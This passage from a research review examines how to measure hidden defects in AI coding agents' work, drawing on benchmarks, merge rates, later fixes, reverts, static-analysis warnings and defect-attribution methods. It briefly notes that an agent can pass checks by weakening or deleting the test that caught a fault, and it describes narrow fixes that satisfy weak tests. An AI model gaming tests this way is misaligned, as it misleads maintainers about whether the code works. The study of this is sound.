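| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 22.1 points | 29.5% | 34.3 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 22.1 points | 35.8% | 35.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 23.8 points | 35.6% | 32.0 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 5.0 points | 53.6% | 12.5 points |

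The middle columns are the better measure of hidden defects, because a patch that ignores a requirement stated in the instructions does not do what the user asked. If the instructions omit a requirement, the agent has to guess, and some violations resemble the false fails that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. An experienced contributor might infer some of these requirements from the surrounding code, however.

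GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest model, has the smallest gap per task but the largest share of bad patches among those that pass. METR's merge decisions and the *SWE-ABS* regrading showed a similar pattern. The comparison here is rough because GPT-4o-mini's share is based on 28 patches and could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. The four models also differ in size and developer, so the differences between them cannot be read as a trend over time.

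Stating the requirement narrowed the gap for every model, but a gap can also narrow because fewer patches pass the functional tests, which is not an improvement. GPT-5.5's gap shrank by 12.2 points, and 11.5 of these came from more patches passing both sets of tests. GPT-5.4-mini's shrank by 13.2 points, but only 3.3 came from more patches passing both sets, and the other 9.9 came from fewer passing the functional tests. Chance may explain part of that 9.9-point drop, because each model had only one attempt per task in each condition.

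Models had particular trouble with requirements to handle cases beyond the one reported. Among patches that passed the functional tests, GPT-5.5's met 63% of these requirements and GPT-5.4-mini's met 46%. The models did better on requirements to preserve the difference between a missing value and an empty one, meeting 82% and 74% respectively. Narrow fixes that clear the reported symptom can also pass SWE-bench's weak tests.

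The researchers kept only tasks in which a natural-looking fix could break the requirement, so the overall violation rate of 34.3% (221 of 644 passing patches) does not apply to ordinary work. This selection matters less when comparing models on the same tasks. Both grades come from ordinary tests, so anyone can repeat the measurement on a later model.

### PACE-Bench: complete features in company code

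SWE-Gate's tasks are small repairs. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACE-Bench, a set of 43 larger tasks, each a feature that developers requested in a company repository. The researchers, from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, turned each request into a full requirements document. The median reference solution changes 1,465 lines in 15 files.

Domain experts audited 750 acceptance criteria. A language model gives the patch 1 point for each criterion it covers, 0.5 for each it partly covers and 0 for each it misses. The points are weighted by factors such as business importance. A task counts as completely delivered if the patch scores at least 95 out of 100 and misses no criteria.

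GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average score, 78.1, but completed only 6 of the 43 features (14.0%). Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 61.7 and completed 3.

The difference between 78.1% and 14.0% is not a hidden-defect gap, because the evaluation has no functional test suite and so neither number measures how good the patches appeared to be. Much of the difference also comes from requiring a patch to meet every criterion. Tasks have about 17 criteria on average, and an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would meet all 17 only 42% of the time.

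Incomplete implementation and missing integration account for 72% of the lost points. In a typical integration failure, the agent writes a component but never connects it to the rest of the program. The component could pass its own unit tests even though users can't reach it.

PACE-Bench also provides unusually detailed evidence on how well a language model judges patches. Three technical reviewers re-examined all 750 verdicts on one model's patches, and the full grading procedure agreed with their consensus 95.2% of the time. A plain request to the same kind of judge produced only 77.6% agreement. Removing the detailed acceptance conditions from the full procedure lowered agreement to 70.3%. Having the judge give its verdict directly, instead of rating each condition and letting fixed rules combine the ratings, lowered it to 76.3%. Showing the judge the whole patch instead of selected evidence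 had a smaller effect, lowering agreement to 87.7%. The detailed conditions were not enough by themselves, since adding them to the plain request produced only 76.0% agreement.

As a further check, the researchers submitted deliberately worthless patches. Empty and unrelated patches scored 0, and patches with the expected names but no working code scored 4. The human-approved solutions averaged 98.

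Judging the same patches three times gave nearly identical average scores of 66.7, 66.5 and 66.4, but the number of completely delivered features was 3, 2 and 3. Each feature changes the completion rate by 2.3 percentage points, so small differences in that rate mean little. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is also one of the ranked models. It placed fifth of the eight main models, which is no sign of favouritism, but its grades were compared with human reviewers' on patches by Qwen3.7-Max, so the comparison cannot show how Opus grades its own work.

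Liu and colleagues also report average scores of 59.4, 61.3 and 63.0 for three successive releases of their company's agent software, all run with Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 43 tasks. The engineers had used failures on these tasks to decide what to improve, so some of the gain may not extend to other work.

### Whether a rising score means a shrinking gap

A higher FrontierCode score means that more patches meet the maintainers' requirements. Whether the gap shrinks also depends on how many more patches pass the tests. An invented example with 100 tasks shows how the score can rise without the gap shrinking.

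| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 50 | 75 |
| Also meet the other blockers on correctness | 40 | 60 |
| Also meet the blockers on style and scope | 25 | 50 |
| Pass the tests but are not mergeable | 25 | 25 |
| Pass the tests but behave wrongly | 10 | 15 |

The pass rate rises from 25% to 50%, and the hidden-defect gap grows from 10 to 15 points. The gap between passing and mergeable patches stays at 25 points because the number of correct patches refused for style or scope falls from 15 to 10. If the later model had only learned to write `LOG_WARNING()` calls the way maintainers like them, its score would have risen with no change in hidden defects.

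The published FrontierCode results include final scores but not a separate count of the patches that passed the tests. The score on version 1.1 rose by 16.2 points from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5. The gap widened if the share of patches passing the tests rose by much more than that, and narrowed if it rose by much less.

A high score limits how large the gap between passing the tests and meeting maintainers' requirements can be. A patch must pass the correctness tests to score anything, and the pass rate can't exceed 100%. Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the easiest third of the first version, so the gap there was at most about 13 points. On Diamond, where the score was 13.4%, the gap could be as large as 87 points, which is too loose a limit to be useful.

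SWE-Gate reports both numbers and leaves style out, so running each new model on its 303 tasks would produce the series that FrontierCode lacks. Its tasks and data are public, though, so later models may train on them. Cognition could supply a series based on private tasks without rerunning anything, because its grader already checks each criterion separately. It would need to publish, for every model on a single version of the benchmark, the share of patches that pass the tests, the share that also clear the other correctness blockers, and the share that clear every blocker.

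## Merge decisions on real pull requests opened by agents

FrontierCode and SWE-Gate test agents on tasks that researchers prepared. Agents also open pull requests in real projects, and the share of these that merged on GitHub within two weeks rose from 83% to 90% between February and September 2026. How much of that rise reflects better code depends on how projects decide what to merge.

### How researchers collect agents' pull requests

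Most studies use AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan released in 2025. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes the traces that identify each agent. Codex, Copilot and Cursor start the branch name with their own name (a branch is the separate copy of the code they work on). Devin submits from its own account, and Claude Code adds a line to the description that names Claude as co-author. A pull request without such a trace counts as human, so some of the "human" code in these studies probably came from agents.

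The fourth version of AIDev contains 2.7 million agent pull requests up to October 2025, including 71,677 in repositories with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity). A fifth version extends to March 2026. Another dataset, MOSAIC-3M, covers only June to August 2025 but includes human pull requests for comparison.

A merge rate can be the share of all pull requests that were merged, or the share of only those no longer open. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) uses all 33,596 pull requests in an earlier version of AIDev and finds a merge rate of 71.5%. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes open pull requests. Its data contain 625 merged pull requests, 480 closed without merging and 157 still open, so the merge rate is 57% without the open ones and 50% with them.

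Leaving out open pull requests inflates the merge rate for recent months, because projects merge faster than they reject. In Qi and colleagues' data, about 94% of merges but only 74% of rejections happened within a week of the agent opening the pull request, so a true merge rate of 57% would appear as 62% if measured after one week.

### Who merged 1,105 performance fixes

Qi and colleagues studied changes meant to make software run faster or use less memory. These suit a study of hidden defects because researchers can rerun the code and measure whether the promised improvement is real. The team filtered the 71,677 pull requests by their wording, had language models label the 7,660 that remained, and checked the 1,613 likely cases by hand. They confirmed 1,262 performance fixes by six agents, of which 1,105 were no longer open.

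Projects merged 57% of these 1,105 fixes. The merge rate was 44% in the third of repositories with the most stars and 64% in the third with the fewest. Rates varied more between agents than between these groups of repositories. The table compares the agents' rates for performance fixes with those that *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports for all kinds of task.

| Agent | All tasks, merged share of those opened | Performance fixes, merged share of those closed | Merged fixes that the person running the agent merged |
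|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 73% | 81% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 73% | 84% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 42% | 95% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 50% | Bot account |
| Devin | 53.8% | 30% | Bot account |
| Jules (Google) | Not covered | 73% (of 15) | Bot account |

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests under their users' names, so the users can merge their own pull requests, and they usually do. Copilot, Devin and Jules open pull requests from bot accounts, so a different account has to merge them, though that account may belong to the developer who assigned the task.

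Of the 306 fixes that people merged from their own agents, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those 209 have no written comment from a person. One of the 306 was a 19-line change by Codex to wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio. The change was meant to store a recording's frequency data so that the program would not recompute it whenever the user zooms. The owner merged it four minutes after opening it. The new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so the program still recomputes the frequencies for decoded audio every time.

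### What rejections and reruns reveal about the code

A rejection says little about whether the code was wrong. In 61% of the 480 rejections, nobody gave a reason, and 37% closed within a day without a word from any person. The reasons that people did state were spread widely:

| Stated reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Inactivity (almost all closed by Devin itself) | 9% |
| The change was incorrect or broke something | 8% |
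| The maintainer disliked the design | 6% |
| Doubt that the change made the software faster | 6% |
| Another change replaced it | 5% |

This pattern also appears outside performance work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests of all kinds by hand and concluded that outcomes alone are not enough to judge an agent. Only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests it examined were clear agent failures, according to the summary in *Who Finishes the Job?*.

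Qi and colleagues then drew a sample of 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. For 23 of them, they managed to run the software before and after the change. A claim counted as reproduced if the measured gain was at least half the claimed gain, so a claimed threefold speed-up had to reach at least twofold. Six claims held, 4 held partly and 13 failed. In 6 of the 13 failures, the fix made the software slower. However, in 16 of the 23 cases the agent doing the rerun had to invent the workload, and a different workload might have given another result.

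The reruns of merged fixes are more directly relevant to hidden defects. The researchers chose 30 merged fixes that changed at least one test and measured each at three workload sizes. At the largest size, 18 delivered the improvement, 3 fell short of the claimed number, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. These results cannot be compared with those for rejected fixes, because the researchers selected and measured the two groups differently.

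They also generated tests for every changed line and looked for inputs on which the old and new code behaved differently. In 14 of the 30 merged fixes, the behaviour changed in a way the description did not mention. In 10 of those 14, the new code either failed where the old code had not or gave a different result, on an input it was meant to handle. A rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through again when more than 1,024 clients were active. A faster search in a Java library could no longer find a key if the user had inserted the keys in descending order, a defect the project later fixed.

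These ten are probably escaped defects in the strict sense, since a person had accepted every change. The researchers picked fixes that were easy to build and run, so a third is not an estimate for agents' merged work in general. They also did not put human fixes through the same procedure.

The tests submitted with the fixes gave little protection. In 17 of the 28 cases where these tests ran on the old code, they passed there too, so they could not show whether the fix worked. One Copilot pull request in the full sample added a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. Before the change, the function took about 41 microseconds, so the test would fail only if the code became more than 2,000 times slower.

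### Why the monthly merge rate misleads

Between January and April 2025, nearly all the performance fixes came from Devin, and projects merged almost none of them. From May 2025, the monthly merge rate stayed between 53% and 69%. OpenAI released Codex that month, and work from Copilot and other agents also entered the data, so the jump may reflect the change in agents rather than a sudden improvement in AI-written code.

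The merge rates across all kinds of task show how large this effect can be. Projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and 51% of those from the other four agents combined. If Codex goes from nothing to 65% of all agent pull requests, its share of that dataset, the pooled merge rate rises from 51% to 71% even if no agent has improved.

Acceptance rates vary as much between projects as between agents. Repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of their agent pull requests accepted 33% of the new performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Repositories accepted 37% of fixes from agents with no earlier pull requests there, compared with 70% from agents that already had 20 or more merges there. If developers stop sending agents' work to projects that refuse it, the pooled acceptance rate will rise even if nothing else changes.

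The content of a fix mattered little by comparison. Merged and rejected fixes had similar causes and tests, and projects accepted 55% of fixes that changed a test and 58% of those that did not. Deletions made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes (26%) than in rejected ones (15%), and this was the only measured property that consistently differed between the two groups.

Some evidence suggests that merge decisions respond to quality. Qi and colleagues gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, by the same agent in the same repository, and hid the outcomes. The model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, mostly because it was easier to read and added less complexity. Some outcomes may have been in the model's training data, and some merged fixes already included corrections from review. Still, 33 of 40 is far above chance, so the merge rate for one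 agent in one project is probably more informative about quality than a rate pooled across agents and projects.

Five large projects merged 41% of agent pull requests, nearly all from Devin, and 80% of human ones. Among pull requests that a second person had approved, the rates were 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Much of the overall difference arose because human authors often used their right to merge their own work without approval. In crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines of code, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and the project merged the change within 14 minutes.

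Mazloomzadeh and colleagues remove part of the problem by following each of 489 Python repositories over time. They divide the span between a repository's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods, and find that merge rates stayed fairly stable across them. One project's first period may fall at the same time as another's last, so the result is better evidence of how projects get used to agents than of how agents changed from month to month.

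### Agents leave existing tests alone more often than people do

Maintainers who do not read the code closely often rely on passing tests, but these are a less reliable check when the tests have not kept up with the code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of one. All came from 391 Java repositories and were merged between January 2025 and April 2026.

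Across all repositories, about 60% of pull requests changed test code, both with and without agents. Within the same repository, and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high for pull requests with agents. If people change tests in 60% of cases, agents would do so in about 71%. The difference did not appear in the pooled comparison because projects that use agents heavily have different testing habits from projects that do not.

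The extra activity consisted of new tests. The odds that a pull request added tests were 1.50 to 1.58 times as high for agents as for people, depending on the kind of change. The odds that it modified existing tests were 0.70 to 0.76 times as high, and the odds that it deleted any were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high. If people modify an existing test in 40% of their pull requests, agents would do so in 32% to 34%.

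This could be a good sign. An agent can get faulty code to pass by weakening or deleting the test that caught the fault, and these figures suggest that merged agent work contains less of that than one might fear. But an old test can keep passing after it has stopped checking anything relevant. Suppose a shop changes its delivery charge to depend on the customer's region, and the old test only checks that the charge is above zero. The test will pass for any positive charge, even if it is wrong for the region. Milanese and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour, because the agents reacted to failures.

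New tests help check new code only if they run it. Milanese and colleagues found no difference in how well the two groups' tests covered the code they changed. They also cite Dipongkor and colleagues' study of 4,882 agent pull requests, in which existing tests ran 61.5% of the newly added lines in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests raised this coverage in 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. In the remaining cases, passing the agents' tests gave no more evidence about the new lines than passing the existing tests did.

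### How much time maintainers have to check

Maintainers say they have too much to read. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* describes an October 2026 Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were "low quality or AI-generated", with the share close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers of these projects named burnout as their main worry.

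These are opinions, not counts, and the phrase covers both poor work and any work by an AI system. The answers about checking habits are probably more reliable, because respondents were describing their own practices. About a quarter of maintainers had no check for AI-assisted code, and three quarters used AI tools to help vet submissions.

Records from GitHub also suggest that agents' work gets light review. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examines pull requests from June and July 2025. Among outside contributors without merge rights, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower if an agent had written the pull request. Even when agents changed both a program and the files that control how it is built and deployed, 43% to 56% of the changes merged without outside review, typically in about half an hour. These records cover only two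 months, so they can't show whether review was getting lighter.

### Later fixes and reverts

Later fixes are better evidence about merged code than the merge itself. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests in popular repositories for 30 days each. It searched for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files, and found a candidate for 22.9% of the merges. Two people and a language model then judged whether each candidate repaired something the earlier change had introduced, which verified a fix for 4.5% of the merges.

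Over a shared period, the rate was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived in the first week. The true number of defects must be higher, because the method misses fixes that touch other files or take longer than a month.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted reverts, in which a project undoes a change. The results look quite different:

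| Agent | Verified fix within 30 days (*Who Finishes the Job?*) | Revert within 90 days (Kraishan) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% (of 63) | 10.5% |

Codex has the highest rate of fixes and the lowest rate of reverts. Kraishan's rate for people is 11.5%, so Codex appears about twice as reliable as a human developer by this measure. However, *Who Finishes the Job?* finds agents as a group less reliable.

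The measure of reverts is loose. Kraishan looked at the file that each pull request changed most and counted a revert if the message of any commit to that file in the next 90 days suggested one, but that commit may have undone somebody else's change. The comparison with people also pools different repositories. All the human pull requests came from 810 repositories, whereas about 70% of the agent pull requests in the dataset came from others. The odds ratio of 1.62 deserves more weight because it compares more similar cases and relies on people's and a model's reading of each fix.

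Other studies also disagree. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counts reverts of single commits and reports a rate of 1.1% for Claude Code and 1.6% for people, but the rate for another agent, OpenHands, was 34% above the human rate. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones and found that the agents' work introduced bugs at a similar or lower rate, with mostly insignificant differences. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that such disagreements come largely from how studies measure, such as whether they track lines, files or whole pull requests and whether they pool results from different agents.

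A fault gets fixed only if somebody notices it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the same agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes. A developer who keeps working on the same code with an agent will notice more of the agent's mistakes than one who merges a change and moves on, so a higher fix rate can partly reflect more attention rather than more faults.

To show a trend, a study would have to group pull requests by the month they merged and follow each group for the same length of time. *Who Finishes the Job?* and Kraishan each give one rate for the whole period, and their data stop in July 2025. The fifth version of AIDev covers later months, but many of its pull requests lack a list of changed files. Soualhi and Suleiman found that the list was missing for none in January 2025, more than 30% by October and 66% in March 2026. Without that list, nobody can link a fix to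 the change it repairs. If the lists were missing at random, a true fix rate of 4.5% would appear as about 1.5% in March 2026, even among merges whose own files are known, and agents' code would seem to have improved threefold.

### When a rising merge rate means better code

Let *q* be the share of pull requests that are sound, *a* the share of sound ones that projects merge, and *b* the share of faulty ones that they merge. Then

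merge rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

The merge rate rises when agents write better code (*q* goes up), but also when projects reject fewer sound changes (*a* goes up) or accept more faulty ones (*b* goes up). In an invented example with 100 pull requests, either of two very different developments raises the rate from 60% to 70%.

| | Sound | Faulty | Sound and merged | Faulty and merged | Merge rate | Faulty share of merged changes |
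|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 48 | 12 | 60% | 20% |
| Better code, same review | 80 | 20 | 64 | 6 | 70% | 9% |
| Same code, lighter review | 60 | 40 | 48 | 22 | 70% | 31% |

A rise in the merge rate points to better code if it appears within the same repositories, for the same agents and kinds of task, and among pull requests that someone other than the agent's user reviewed. This holds only if reviewers also spend at least as long on each change as before, and the share of merges that need a fix within a set time does not go up. Lighter review is the more likely explanation if more people merge their own agents' work, merges happen faster and with fewer comments, and later fixes become more common.

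Review time is an imperfect guide even then. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that merges that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review when all repositories were pooled, but the difference was not significant within repositories. Difficult changes get longer reviews and have more faults, which can hide the benefit of careful reading.

GitHub's figure, which rose from 83% to 90%, combines all agents and all projects. No published figures show who merged those changes, how long anyone spent reading them or how many needed repair. The hidden-defect gap could therefore have either narrowed or widened during the rise.

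## Following AI-written commits through the life of a repository

Merge records stop at the merge, and the studies that count later fixes and reverts cover only the next one to three months. Some defects take longer to appear. Researchers can instead start from the commit, Git's record of a saved change, and check what happened to its code in later versions of the repository.

### How *Debt Behind the AI Boom* links warnings to commits

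Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 public repositories. They worked in five steps:

1. They searched GitHub's public activity log from January 2024 to March 2026 for account names, author names, email addresses and "Co-authored-by" lines that identify an AI tool.
2. They applied the same rules to the full history of every matching repository. They kept repositories with at least 100 stars and with code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and assistants with more than 10,000 commits.
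3. They ran static-analysis tools on each changed file as it stood just before and just after the commit. Static analysis examines code without running it and warns of patterns that often cause trouble.
4. They matched the warnings from before and after, so that a warning that had only moved down the file did not count as new. A new warning counted against the commit only if it fell on a line that the commit had changed.
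5. They ran the tools again on the latest version of the repository and looked for the same warning beside the same code.

The fourth step misses some faults. If a commit deletes a variable's definition, the error appears on unchanged lines that still use the variable, so the step doesn't count it against the commit. The fifth step counts a warning as resolved even if somebody deleted the whole file for an unrelated reason.

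The tools found 484,366 new warnings in 9.1% of the commits. Most were about code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain.

| Type of warning | New warnings | Share of all | Commits with at least one | Warnings per such commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | 17 |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | 18 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | 4 |

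Only about one commit in 180 produced correctness warnings, but those commits produced 18 each on average. More than 80% of these warnings were about undefined names, and one missing definition can trigger a warning at every use of the name. The number of commits with warnings is therefore a better guide than the number of warnings.

The choice of measure also affects how the assistants compare:

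| Assistant | Commits | Commits with a new warning | Correctness warnings per 100 commits | Security warnings per 100 commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 138,249 | 11.5% | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 118,012 | 7.5% | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Cursor | 19,587 | 10.9% | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Devin | 14,302 | 9.4% | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemini | 12,429 | 14.8% | 5.4 | 6.2 |

Copilot has the smallest share of commits with a warning but the second-highest rate of correctness warnings. A few large commits could explain this, and developers may also give different work to different assistants. Liu and colleagues did not compare the assistants with people, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, which makes it hard to assemble a reliable human-only group. The figures therefore can't be used to judge whether AI-written code is worse than human code.

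### Why a warning is not a defect

One of the security warnings concerns a Copilot commit to the project hysteria2. The committed code stopped a system service by running a command with the option `shell=True`. This option is dangerous if a program inserts a user's text into the command, because the user could then add their own commands. Here the command was fixed text, so nobody could exploit it unless a later change brought in outside input.

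A correctness warning in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, was more serious, though it also counts as one warning. Devin had added a call that passed a variable named `cache`, which was never defined in the function. Python stops with an error whenever it reaches that line, and the fault remained for 42 days.

Two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand and agreed that 85.9% described a real issue, meaning that the code had the reported problem, whether or not the program misbehaved. If the sample resembled the whole collection, about 88 of the 99 warnings were code smells and six concerned correctness.

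Static analysis also misses most of the hidden defects described in earlier sections. CodeStory's SymPy patch, which skipped a necessary check, was valid Python with every name defined. The tools found correctness warnings in about 0.5% of commits, while *Who Finishes the Job?* verified a repair within 30 days for 4.5% of merged agent pull requests. The rates are not directly comparable because a pull request can contain several commits, but many faults that developers later repair probably produce no warning.

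AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 removed, 432,748 introduced). But they introduced more correctness warnings than they removed, and about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed.

### How many warnings remain

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the warnings they could follow were still present in the latest version of the repository. They report survival by age but not by assistant or type of warning.

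| Time since the commit | Commits | New warnings | Warnings per commit | Still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 17,612 | 21,421 | 1.2 | 22.8% |
| 6 to 9 months | 56,955 | 89,135 | 1.6 | 19.4% |
| 3 to 6 months | 79,986 | 111,551 | 1.4 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 147,979 | 242,793 | 1.6 | 21.3% |

Nearly four fifths of the newest warnings had disappeared within three months. The oldest group has the second-largest share of its warnings left, though it would have the smallest if every group had lost warnings at the same pace. The early warnings may have been of a more lasting kind, or a few large commits may dominate each group. The manual check found that 15 of 99 warnings had the wrong survival status, so differences of a few percentage points between groups deserve little weight.

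The total number of surviving warnings had passed 100,000 by February 2026. Much of that growth came from the rising number of AI commits, almost half of which were less than three months old.

### What each way of attributing code to AI misses

Metadata rarely gives a false match. All 99 commits that Liu and colleagues could check came from the assistant named in the metadata. But metadata does miss some agent commits. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found 24% more of them by adding traces from pull requests to those from commit messages and accounts. OpenAI's Codex opened most of the agent pull requests in the AIDev data but is not among the five assistants in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, probably because it marks its branches more reliably than its commits.

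A trace of AI in a commit, such as a co-author line, reveals little about how much of the code the assistant wrote. *We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier* separates agents that work almost alone, agents that a developer steers, and commits with little more than a co-author line. The mix can change from year to year, and so can developers' willingness to keep the co-author line.

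A classifier can look for AI-written code that isn't labelled as such. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied a combination of detectors to commits made between 2022 and 2025 in GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The code the detectors classified as AI-written was mostly tests, documentation and routine code, while people still wrote most of the core logic. Some types of weakness were unusually common in the code classified as AI-written, and nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects. AI-introduced defects lasted longer where review was shallow.

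A link to a known vulnerability is stronger evidence of harm than a static-analysis warning, but it covers only security faults that somebody has found and published. Detectors' labels of AI authorship are also less certain than metadata. Wang and colleagues tested their detectors on human code from 2008 to 2010, which no language model can have written, and on AI code that 11 models wrote for 165 set tasks. A detector could do well on this test by recognising old code, or by recognising the subject, since web and application code made up 56% of the AI files and 26% of the human ones. It might then label a modern human programmer's code as AI-written. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) points out a similar limit in another detector, whose 99.2% accuracy applies only to Python written by ChatGPT.

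Even a good classifier can create a false trend. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of AI files correctly and mislabels 5% of human files. Suppose also that 10% of AI files and 5% of human files have a defect, and that these rates stay the same every year.

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI files among 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| AI files labelled as AI | 95 | 380 |
| Human files labelled as AI | 45 | 30 |
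| Measured defect rate of "AI" files | 8.4% | 9.6% |

The measured rate rises even though neither kind of code has changed. In the early year, human files made up a third of the files labelled as AI, which lowered that year's rate.

Researchers can also start with repairs and collect commits in which developers blame AI-written code for the fault they fixed. Such a collection can show what kinds of fault occur, but it cannot give a defect rate because it leaves out AI-written code that nobody had to repair. It also misses fixes that don't mention AI, and it may grow simply because blaming AI becomes more common.

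Researchers who generate the code themselves know which code is AI-written. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to give agents issues that people resolved before 2021, along with the code as it stood then, and compare the agents' fixes with the human ones. The study is a registered plan without results. It will compare the fixes using static analysis and code metrics. Nobody will use the agents' versions, so no users will find their defects.

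### Tracing a fix back to the commit that caused the fault

The usual way to find the origin of a defect is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It has three steps:

1. Find commits that fix bugs, usually from their messages or their links to bug reports.
2. List the old lines that each fix changed or deleted.
3. Use `git blame`, which shows the last commit to change each line, to find where those lines came from. Treat that earlier commit as the cause.

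SZZ would work well on the Firecrawl fault. The maintainer repaired it by removing the undefined argument, and `git blame` on the removed text leads back to Devin's commit. But if somebody had re-indented the line before the fix, SZZ would attribute the fault to that commit instead. *Between the Commits* (2026) lists such reformatting among the method's known sources of error, along with tangled commits, which mix a fix with unrelated changes.

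A fault in Intel's librealsense, software for depth cameras, is harder to trace. Copilot had replaced a number with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but had never defined the constant. Three weeks later a maintainer added the missing line. Because the repair only added a line, SZZ would have no old line to trace and could miss Copilot's mistake. The maintainer's commit also fixed a separate problem with the frame rate. SZZ would trace any lines changed for that fix as well, and could attribute the missing constant to someone who had nothing to do with it.

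These errors can bias a comparison in either direction. If an agent often tidies old code, SZZ will attribute to it faults that people wrote years earlier. If an agent typically errs by leaving something out, SZZ will miss those faults, because developers repair omissions by adding lines. If agents do more tidying in one year than in another, the number of faults that SZZ traces to them will change even if they make the same number of mistakes.

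*Between the Commits* points out that studies of finished commits also miss errors that somebody corrected before committing. This affects measurements of how often agents make mistakes, but not counts of escaped defects, since the corrected errors never reached the code base.

### Comparing code at the same age

Developers have had less time to find the defects in recent code. In a hypothetical project, developers merge 1,000 changes in each of three months and, at the end of 2026, count the defects found so far.

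| Changes merged in | Age at the end of 2026 | Defects found so far | Defects found in the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 3 years | 60 | 20 |
| January 2025 | 2 years | 50 | 20 |
| July 2026 | 6 months | 30 | 30 |

The newest changes produced 50% more defects in their first six months than the 2024 changes did (last column). The code appears twice as reliable as in 2024 in the third column, but that column does not compare the groups at the same age. A fair trend also has to leave out changes that are less than six months old.

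Neither *Debt Behind the AI Boom* nor *AI Code in the Wild* shows how defects in code of the same age changed across 2024, 2025 and 2026. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* measures survival rates at a single date, so each group has a different age, and its data end in March 2026. *AI Code in the Wild* stops in 2025. The studies of reverts and later fixes don't show this trend either.

The warnings per commit in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* avoid the problem of age, because the tools examined every commit as it stood when it was made. They show no clear trend, averaging 1.2 in the oldest group and 1.6, 1.4 and 1.6 in the later ones, and most are code smells. The mix of assistants may also have changed, which could affect these averages because Claude's commits average 1.95 warnings and Copilot's 1.3.

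Researchers could measure survival better in the same repositories by checking out each one as it stood 90 days after every AI commit and counting how many of the commit's new warnings remained. Git keeps old versions, so researchers could do this today for commits from 2024, 2025 and early 2026.

### When people search harder for faults

Comparing code at the same age is not enough if people have become better at finding defects. Suppose developers merge 1,000 changes in early 2025 and another 1,000 in early 2026, and we count the defects found in each group within six months of merging.

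| | 2025 | 2026, same quality | 2026, half as many defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Share found within six months | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Defects recorded | 20 | 50 | 25 |

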